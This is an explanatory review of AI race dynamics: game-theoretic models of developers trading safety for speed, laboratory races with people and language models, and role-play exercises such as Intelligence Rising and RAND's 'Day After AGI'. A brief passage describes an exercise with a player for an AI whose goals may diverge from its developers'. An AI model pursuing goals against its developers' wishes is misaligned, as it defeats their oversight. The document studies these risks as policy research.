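Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example shows both effects. If the unit of time is a year, continued racing brings disaster after one year on average. Suppose each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival would follow if it stopped first. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first can be worthwhile. The example shows that a modest improvement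 in monitoring could make an agreement harder to sustain, though the exact durations aren't a guide to the real world.

The result depends on the assumption that a firm can't restart once it has stopped. Firms that could restart would risk less by stopping first, but they would then have to worry about their rivals resuming work.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

An agreement needs less trust if each side can punish the other for breaking it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) asks whether the leader in an AI race could persuade the laggard to drop out. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology if they promise not to build nuclear weapons.

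In their model, two states fund research and make discoveries by chance. Each discovery is useful in itself, and any of them might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that brings the winner lasting benefit and the loser lasting harm. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both states. Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one it has already tested, so the gap between them stays constant. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing.

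Paying the laggard wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge with it. The laggard could take one large payment and go on racing. If the leader paid in instalments instead, it would have no reason to keep paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to threaten it. The laggard can foresee this, so it would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, and that threat gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise.

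The gap between the leader and the laggard can be too small or too large for a deal. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win, while one that is very far behind has nothing to bargain with. In one example, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard breaks the deal, and if it is three or more behind, the leader does. This middle range appears when ordinary AI discoveries are fairly valuable and the stakes of transformative AI are high. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard either drops out without a deal or accepts one. If they are worth a great deal, both sides race whatever the gap.

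Stafford and Trager find that these bargains can work without perfect monitoring. Large-scale cheating would probably require hiring and spending that the other side could see, and the chance to cheat a little might even make a laggard more willing to sign. They also find nuclear history encouraging. About 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons but only nine have, partly because of alliances that promised nuclear protection.

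Such a deal may be harder to reach for AI. Some critics think civilian nuclear assistance has helped spread weapons technology, and the overlap could be greater in AI, where the same discovery may serve both an ordinary product and a transformative system. The laggard would also have to accept that its rival will probably build a transformative system first. It would be unlikely to agree to that in exchange for older technology if it expected to be at the winner's mercy.

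### How many competitors are too many

In the Armstrong model, extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that two is the worst number of competitors.

In Polborn's model, each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning a prize, but if any competitor passes an unknown danger point, everyone suffers a disaster. The risk therefore depends only on the least careful competitor. Being more careful than the others lowers a competitor's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all of them end up as reckless as the one that most wants to win. Persuading the others to value winning less would not reduce the risk.

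When there are more competitors, a slightly looser restriction is less likely to decide who wins, but a disaster is just as bad for the competitor that causes it, so each has less reason to take the risk. The table below shows the chance of disaster under Polborn's formula when a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good.

| Competitors | Small advantages matter moderately | Small advantages matter a great deal |
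|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

So even competitors that fear disaster far more than they want to win can run an enormous risk. Polborn's result about numbers holds as long as no competitor values winning more than it fears disaster.

In Polborn's earlier model, restrictions don't directly use up resources, and another competitor adds no risk unless it is less careful than everyone else. The later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Polborn and colleagues points to the opposite conclusion because safety uses resources that a firm could have spent on speed. The earlier model seems to fit a decision about how much independence to give a finished system, while the later one fits a decision about how to divide researchers and computing power. AI companies make both decisions, so neither paper settles whether having more competitors is more dangerous.

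Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when enough firms compete, sensible firms keep pursuing AGI even though the expected value of reaching it is negative. Suppose a firm values winning at 1 and a disaster at −1. If it stays out, its rivals have a 50% chance of causing a disaster, so its expected payoff is −0.5. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 55%, but the firm has a one-in-three chance of winning if there is no disaster, so its expected payoff is −0.4. The firm therefore joins, although it would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give it a payoff of 0.

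This could explain why some executives call for regulation while investing billions in development. Bueno de Mesquita observes, in an article from his university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), that firms may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure on all of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes another reason to continue, which it calls the "Saviour's Trap". When competitors differ in how safe they expect their AI to be, one that thinks its own system would be the safest has an extra reason to finish first.

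In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it safer depends on the number of firms. Extra funding can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because they may spend enough on safety, but it can increase the risk when there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore do harm in some markets. As in the Armstrong model, the race can also become safer if one firm convincingly promises to be cautious, because its rivals then take more care.

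### Penalties when developers copy success

Developers may copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating their best response to everyone else. Han and colleagues assume this in *To regulate or not* and the models that followed it, which use evolutionary game theory to work out which kinds of conduct spread through a population.

Suppose that unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but each has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Suppose also that the prize is close and valuable enough to outweigh everything else. Two safe developers who meet share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they reach it sooner and risk a setback, so their average gain per unit of time is 1.5(1 − *p*) times as large. They do better than two safe developers if *p* is below 33%. But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which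 gives others an extra reason to copy it. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, unsafe developers are more successful if *p* is below 78%.

Penalties for unsafe conduct are therefore useful when *p* is between 33% and 78%, because developers would all be better off if everyone were safe but tend to copy those who aren't. Above 78%, safe conduct spreads without penalties. Below 33%, faster progress is worth the setbacks, so penalties hold back useful innovation. Han and colleagues also find that when the prize is a long way off, developers should, under some conditions, take more risks than they do. These conclusions are based only on developers' gains and losses. If setbacks also harmed people outside the race, penalties could be justified at a much lower risk.

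Rewards and promises can avoid some of the harm that penalties cause. Han and colleagues found that rewarding safe developers can help them move faster without discouraging innovation. In their model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), developers choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely, and only those who break it are punished. When the prize was close, this gave good results for society at every level of risk.

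Evolutionary models often leave out developers who respond to what their rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* includes a small model with such developers. When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, the most successful strategy is always to be unsafe. At 60%, it is to start unsafely and then copy the rival's previous move. At 90%, it is to start safely and then copy. If developers copy each other in this way, a race that starts unsafely may stay unsafe.

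### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The same factors appear in the simple choice between racing and holding back. If *q* is the chance that a rival holds back, a company does better to hold back when

*q* × (mutual restraint − racing alone) > (1 − *q*) × (mutual race − holding back alone).

Each phrase in brackets stands for the company's payoff from that outcome. High trust means *q* is large. A company might earn trust by letting outsiders confirm that it ran the tests it promised. Shared upside raises the payoff from mutual restraint. Companies might create it by pooling safety research that makes all their products more reliable.

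Low exposure means a company loses little by holding back when its rival doesn't. Companies could reduce their exposure by lengthening testing a week at a time and continuing only if their rivals did the same. Low advantage means a company gains little by racing while others hold back. A regulator could ensure this by keeping untested models off the market, and the windfall clause studied by Bova and colleagues would also help by reducing the winner's profits.

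Penalties can offset exposure. If holding back alone gave −10 in Katzke and Futerman's example, *q* would have to be above 58%, but a penalty of 5 for racing alone would lower that threshold to 46%. Companies can therefore make up for limited trust by reducing their exposure or agreeing to penalties.

The remaining factor, shared downside, means that a mutual race is bad for everyone. For example, an accident might lead governments to restrict the whole industry. A shared downside encourages cooperation only if a company can avoid some of the harm by holding back. A catastrophe that strikes everyone also harms a company that holds back alone, which is why the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep racing.

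The following table shows how the main factors affect the danger in each model.

| Factor | Effect on danger | Model | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher enmity | Raises it or leaves it unchanged | Armstrong and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues | None found in either model |
| Laggard catches up | Raises it | Armstrong and colleagues | Capabilities are public and the higher score always wins |
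| Laggard catches up | Lowers it | Stafford and colleagues | Enmity is high, the laggard is capable and both can wait |
| Powerful technology becomes safer | Raises it | Stafford and colleagues | The advance persuades states that were holding back to deploy |
| Capabilities become public instead of private | Usually lowers it | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck matters enough; otherwise it can raise the danger |
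| Loser can also cause a disaster | Raises it | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Competitors care who wins |
| More trust that a rival will stop | Lowers it | Fudenberg and Koh | Trust passes a threshold that depends on monitoring speed |
| Faster news that a rival has stopped | Raises or lowers it | Fudenberg and Koh | It can prevent a joint stop, but very fast news makes stopping first worthwhile |
| Leader shares technology for restraint | Lowers it | Stafford and Trager | The gap suits both sides and each can return to racing |
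| More competitors | Lowers it | Polborn | Restrictions have no direct cost and the least careful competitor sets the risk |
| More competitors | Raises it | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed and safety compete for the same resources |
| More resources for each firm | Raises or lowers it | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The effect reverses at a critical number of firms |
| Penalties for unsafe conduct | Lowers it | Han and colleagues | Most useful at intermediate risk; at low risk they hold back innovation |

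## Laboratory races with people and with language models

Formal models rest on assumptions about how competitors respond to risk and to one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han test those assumptions on people. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paid them to race in pairs.

Each player ran a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, the players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit (2p) each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 units each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted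 nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize.

At the end of the race, the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk, set at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk.

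Choosing Unsafe earns a player more in any single round, whatever the rival does, but the risk of a setback can reverse that over a whole race. The table shows a player's average earnings, in units, if each player sticks to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
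| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, both players earn slightly more by racing recklessly, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt. A player choosing between these two plans should be safe at 60% only if the rival is at least 68% likely to be safe too. At 90%, a 3% chance that the rival will be safe is enough.

### Higher risk made little difference

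People who calculated like this would have been much more careful at 90% than at 60%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that the two levels would differ, but they found no difference. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels.

Their other registered prediction also failed. Before the race, players chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Those who preferred the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

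The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference from the other groups. This is weak evidence that risk matters, because the difference was no longer significant in a round-by-round analysis that accounted for players' backgrounds. It is also weak because the 10% group played months later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

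### Copying a rival and falling behind

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Patterns found this way are more likely than results predicted in advance to be flukes.

The clearest pattern was that players chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. In the most detailed analyses, players who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficients of 0.61 to 0.64). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

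The link was weaker in the analysis planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. The odds were only 1.3 times as high in that analysis, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. These analyses also don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, since both depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race. Still, players seem to have responded to their rivals, as we would expect from many repeated games.

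The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were reckless from the start. If the analysis assumes that position has the same effect after every kind of round, leaders appear slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Falling behind appears to make players more reckless only when the analysis lets the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round. The next table shows the results of the version that also accounts for first-round choices.

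| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

When both players had just been safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. Even this result is only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when first-round choices are left out (*p* = 0.113). The other three figures come from adding the published coefficients together, and the paper doesn't test them separately. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same races and found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This experiment gives only tentative support to the idea that laggards are the main source of danger, though a company that sees its rival cutting corners may well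 follow.

### Four simple strategies

The evolutionary model by Fernández Domingos and Han, described earlier, includes players who always play Safe, players who always play Unsafe, and two kinds of copier. One kind of copier starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe, and both then repeat their rival's last move. As the maximum risk rises, the copiers overtake the players who always play Unsafe.

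A strategy of always choosing Safe never survives, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single Unsafe choice gives the rival only a 10% chance of a setback.

The copier that starts with Safe succeeds at 90% because the company that comes second in this game avoids the setback. Against a reckless rival, the copier falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. It collects its round-by-round earnings, while the rival wins the prize and faces the setback. Coming second would not protect the copier from a disaster that struck both companies.

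The model poorly predicts how often people played Unsafe. If it assumes that players strongly copy success, it predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk, but real players chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. It fits better if it assumes that players copy success only weakly and sometimes switch strategies at random.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the two-player game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for the models were:

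| Model | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Players with similar averages can behave very differently. When the researchers sorted the races into 11 common patterns, people showed all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of the patterns, although its average was almost the same as the human one. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it barely predicted what GPT-5-nano would do. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the level of risk. It almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which was closer to the best choice given the payoffs than what the human players did.

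Pham and colleagues warn that a model can make a valid move without understanding the game. They tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it could work out the state of the race after another move only 22% of the time, and a player's expected earnings only 17% of the time. The other models may not have been equally confused, but this result means that their moves alone can't show whether they were weighing risk against speed or following a simpler habit.

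The models were also very sensitive to the prompt. Qwen always chose Safe when the game was about technology, but it chose Unsafe up to a third of the time when the same rules came with a different story. In other tests, describing a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Researchers who use these models to study how executives behave could therefore get very different results depending on how they describe the executive.

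Races among three, four and five copies of the same model don't show whether adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so even a steady rise would have been hard to attribute to the added competitors.

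### From a £2 prize to a real race

The human players were strangers competing for £2, and the most they could lose was a small bonus. Higher stakes might make people more careful about disaster, but they would also make winning more tempting, so it is hard to say which way the results would change. A company's decisions also pass through boards, engineers and lawyers, and a state's through even more people.

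Another limitation is that every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made anyone less careful. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) compared people playing with and without competitors. In the experiment, 260 students guessed the more common colour in a grid of 25 hidden tiles. They could first uncover tiles one at a time, which took time but made a correct guess more likely. Some students earned money for every correct guess, while others generally earned nothing for a correct guess if a competitor had already guessed correctly.

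As the researchers had predicted, competition made students guess sooner. They uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. In another version, students had to solve a sum before uncovering each tile, so they could have competed by working faster instead. They did not work faster, and again they guessed on less information. This is better evidence that competition causes corner-cutting than the AI race experiment provides, although wrong guesses in this task put nobody in danger.

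Experiments on climate change suggest that the threat of a disaster that harms everyone often isn't enough to make people cautious. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game in which six people each receive €40 and must together pay €120 into a common fund over ten rounds. If they fail, they may all lose whatever they have kept. Even when the chance of losing it was 90%, only about half the groups raised enough.

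Groups do much better when they know exactly how much they need to raise. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a similar game with 40 groups, all of which could make non-binding pledges. When players knew that they needed $120, 90% of groups raised it. When they knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240, 30% of groups reached $120. When they learned halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132, 70% did, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement could have been chance. AI developers are more like the groups that didn't know the target, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before loss of control becomes likely.

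### Adding communication and inspection

The players in the AI race experiment couldn't talk to each other. *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (Khan, 2017) tested communication in an arms race game with the structure of a stag hunt, in which players didn't know how inclined their rivals were to arm. Before choosing, players could exchange cheap talk, meaning messages that were free to send and not binding. This made them less likely to choose strategies that led to an arms race, even under conditions in which theory predicts that an arms race is certain without communication.

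In a shared-disaster game in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group was falling short, but had no effect on committed free riders.

A similar result for language models is harder to interpret. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of models chose between attacking and doing nothing, with payoffs ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the game ended at the first attack. Without messages, 65% of games ended in war, compared with 42.5% when the models could send public messages. But each message became visible only in the round after it was sent, and nearly all the wars began in the first round (51 of 52 without messages and 33 of 34 with them). What the messages said therefore can't explain most of the drop, because the models hadn't read any yet.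 Perhaps being told that they could communicate was enough to make them play more cooperatively.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by showing each model the other's message before either acts. According to its title, this stabilises how the models interact, but stable play isn't necessarily safe, for example if both models always race.

In *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984), players could ask to inspect a rival's weapons before making their move, and the rival could refuse. The experiment looked at how players used these requests to communicate their intentions. Refusing a request can also reveal a player's intentions.

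Players in the AI race experiment didn't need inspectors, because the screen showed them their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time, and seeing their rival's choices let them copy reckless ones. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later experiments add commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown. In this experiment, players had no way to promise restraint and could punish a reckless rival only by becoming reckless themselves.

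## Role-played races with officials and experts

Players in the laboratory races could choose only how carefully to develop their AI. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, players can also sign treaties, spy on each other, hire away each other's staff or start a war, as real governments and companies can. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed the game to explore how events might unfold and to teach decision-makers about the risks.

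### How Intelligence Rising works

A standard game has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and a technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Two or three people usually play each team. A session lasts about four hours, and each round represents two years, according to the game guide from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

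Each team has scores for hard power (armed force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, plus a stock of AI talent, which stands for researchers, data and computing power. In each round the teams negotiate, then each commits to two actions without knowing the others' choices. Players can try almost anything, from passing a law to bribing a rival's engineers or blockading Taiwan. One action may be secret, but the other must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players.

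The teams also assign their talent to research. Each advance unlocks products and capabilities that improve a team's scores. For example, a general language model attracts more talent, and automated propaganda adds to soft power. The most advanced level leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues goals, or Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of more specialised systems.

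A team wins by safely developing either form of transformative AI, or by keeping one of its powers at least three points above every other team's for a full round. Everyone loses if transformative AI turns out to be unsafe or if global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero.

A facilitator judges how hard each action would be, usually rolls dice to decide whether it succeeds, and tells the players what happened. The facilitator also controls the rest of the world, including all the other companies, holds an American election every two rounds, and rolls dice to determine whether a finished system is safe.

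### A game that ended in war

One online game, which Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State facilitated, shows how a race can develop even when some players want to prevent it. The two people playing the United States hoped to set up an international body that would speed up safety research and halt most work on capabilities. The person playing China, who had played before, expected the others to cooperate and planned to seem reasonable in negotiations while secretly building up China's cyber power.

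The talks took about six years of game time. American and Chinese forces sank each other's ships near Taiwan, but both sides backed down so that negotiations could continue. All four teams eventually agreed that the United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research.

The agreement had serious gaps. It assigned nobody to check that the governments kept their word, and some of the companies the facilitator controlled had not signed it. An early draft had included a ban on hacking, which would have reduced China's cyber power by one point. The Chinese player left the ban out when copying the text into a new draft, and the American player signed in a hurry without noticing.

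China's cyber power then grew until China was close to winning the game. To prevent this, the American team privately told Alphabet that it would ignore it if the company developed cyber weapons in breach of the agreement. Alphabet tried to build AGI instead. Its player fell into the "Saviour's Trap" described earlier, reasoning that if somebody was going to build AGI, it had better be the company that had done the most safety research.

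Alphabet's player had wanted to do the work in secret but misunderstood the rules and did it openly. The Americans had already used both their actions and failed to think of a response in the two minutes or so they had. China launched cyberattacks and a military strike on Alphabet's headquarters in California, which left the company with too little talent to finish AGI. A newly elected American president retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China's cyber forces were spread around the world and survived. China went on to develop Comprehensive AI Services, spent years checking that they were safe, and used them to establish communist rule over the world.

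One of the American players found it unnerving how easily the team had given up on cooperation once a rival seemed about to win. The player also pointed out that the rules allowed one team to win or everyone to lose, but not everyone to win. The scoring may therefore have caused some of the recklessness. Gruetzemacher thought it unrealistic that Alphabet would break the agreement so openly.

### Patterns across 43 games

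*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games, with almost 200 hours of play, run between September 2020 and July 2024. The evidence comes from Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox, who ran the games. Their co-author Alexander Saeri, who had not run any, gave each facilitator a summary of that person's own notes. Each facilitator then listed lessons separately, and the three sorted the lessons into groups together. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the games, and they give few counts, so "often" and "usually" in the paper mostly reflect what they remember.

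When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety was important, while putting most of their own research into capabilities. As transformative AI came within reach, they rushed to complete the missing safety work and tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such a system the option of waiting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many of the players worried about AI safety in real life. China's years of checking in the game above come close to an exception.

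The teams also tended to form national blocs. The Chinese government and its company effectively acted as one, and their players spent most of the game planning at the same table without being told to. American companies usually sided with Washington, but they wanted favours such as lighter regulation in return and were much more likely to act without the government's knowledge. Late in the game, China often nationalised its company, while the United States more often formed a partnership that left the final decision to deploy with the company.

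Teams frequently stole research secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), partly because one bloc often led in AI while the other led in cyber power. Victims often found out only near the end of the game that they had lost their lead.

In many games, more than one team reached transformative AI in the final round. The facilitator then rolled separately for the safety of each system, and a single failure was enough to cause a bad ending. If three systems each had an 80% chance of being safe, for example, the chance that all three were safe would be only 51%. The Armstrong model doesn't include this added risk from having several systems.

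In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leading side. Players feared that a rival with transformative AI would impose its values on them permanently. They usually began with cyberattacks, but some sent troops, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons. War never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and it gave the survivors a reason to deploy their systems quickly.

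Building up armed forces seemed less destabilising than building up cyber power. The facilitators suggest that this is because armies grow in public, while cyber power can grow in secret, which would be an argument for transparency. Another possible explanation is that players were more willing to hack because they seemed to see it as a smaller offence than using armed force.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Teams rarely prioritized auditing AI companies, and most negotiations in the last round failed for lack of time. American elections could also undo years of diplomacy, especially when a Republican president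 replaced a Democrat and other countries stopped trusting American promises.

### What came before the good outcomes

The games that went well nearly always involved cooperation between states. Players had the best chance of a good outcome if they recognised the danger early, spent years building trust and then signed a treaty with rigorous verification. Pausing before reaching transformative AI also helped, because it gave them time to test the safety measures. Some agreements guaranteed that each country would keep its independence whoever finished first. The facilitators came to see this guarantee as critical, because it removed the loser's main reason to attack.

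*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports a similar pattern in earlier versions of the game. Cooperation was easier if it began early, or if the players recognised a common threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe system that was nearly complete.

In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, and the facilitators think this often helped. But because nearly all the games had such a team, including many that ended badly, its presence can't explain much of why some games ended better than others.

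It is also hard to tell how much the treaties themselves achieved. The study doesn't report how many games ended well, or how many ended badly despite an early agreement. Cautious players may be more likely both to sign treaties and to avoid risks, in which case their games might have gone well without a treaty. Even when everyone kept to a treaty, the players typically still had to roll dice to find out whether the AI was safe.

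### How much the rules and players decide

The game's design partly determined some of the results. Its designers set it up so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that governments usually reacted too late. They also made AI advance faster than they expected in reality, although real progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts.

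The time limit may also encourage cheating, because a team can break a treaty in the last few minutes and the game will end before anyone can punish it. Real governments normally expect to deal with each other for decades. But if they believed that transformative AI would permanently settle the contest, they might behave much like players in a final round.

Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain and only one in Asia. The five conference games were all at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. When these players played China, they were at least as careful about safety as those playing the United States. That is evidence of what they think of Chinese leaders rather than of how those leaders would behave. Similarly, someone who cuts corners while playing a chief executive may be expressing a low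 opinion of chief executives. The facilitators also noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems, including that the same three people helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results. Those three also regularly exchanged lessons, so their recollections are not independent.

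The study did not compare groups playing under different scoring rules. A future study could, for instance, have half the groups play by the existing rules and half by rules that let everyone win together. If the second half raced much less, the scoring would explain much of the racing in the original game.

The AI Futures tabletop exercise has at least tried changing the characters. In one run, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause. In another, China had those qualities instead. The exercise also has a player for the AI, whose goals may or may not match what its developers wanted, whereas in Intelligence Rising a dice roll determines whether they match. But a couple of runs with different players can't show what difference changing the characters made.

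For now, Intelligence Rising is more useful for discovering how an agreement might fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail. The game can reveal problems that few formal models would include, such as a hacking ban that disappears between drafts or a government that has no time left to stop its own company.

### What players learn

CSER's guide says the game is meant to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to people who work on policy in governments and companies. A player who signs an agreement in good faith and then finds that a rival is about to win can feel why two sides may race even though both would prefer not to, which a briefing can only explain. Playing the role of an opponent can also make that side's fears easier to understand.

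The facilitators say that some players changed their beliefs a great deal. Many became less confident in their ability to plan and more aware of how much depends on cybersecurity and computing power. During a typical game, players' concerns also shifted from mainly privacy and bias to catastrophe. This shift is weak evidence of learning, because the AI in the game was becoming more dangerous at the same time.

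Some evidence suggests that acting out a conflict teaches people things that thinking about it doesn't. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict the decisions made in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in each side's position, but groups that played the roles and interacted did much better. This supports using role-play to forecast decisions, but it doesn't show whether players remember the lesson a year later or act on it at work.

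CSER surveys players before and after the game to find out what they learn, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a separate study using surveys and interviews was under way. The team doesn't appear to have published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether an afternoon of play changes more minds than an hour-long lecture would.

For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI rose by 6 percentage points. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The increases were greatest among those who had known least about the subject. Some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, and surveys of players carry the same risk.

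If Intelligence Rising works in a similar way, many of its players had little left to learn about the basic danger. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. AI companies arranged four of the games, and think tanks or other non-profit organisations arranged seven. The study has no category for government departments among the hosts, but a Google DeepMind essay reposted by The Living Library says the more than 250 people who had played by then included participants from government.

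In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios, in the article *Seeing the future of AI*, that he would like to run the game for officials in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration. The game's length may be an obstacle. He said his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and that "it just doesn't work", though a cut-down version takes about three hours.

### Shorter exercises for governments

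The American research organisation RAND runs two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out at roughly 13 people per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

The players in these exercises act as the National Security Council Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. All the players are on the American side, and China's moves are scripted. The exercises can therefore show how one government might reason in a crisis, but not how two governments would react to each other, which is the main appeal of Intelligence Rising.

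*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. It opens with intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Next, a leading American company says it has already built AGI and asks the government for support. The players had to decide how far to believe each claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They knew too little about their own country's companies, so the government needs transparency at home as well as abroad.

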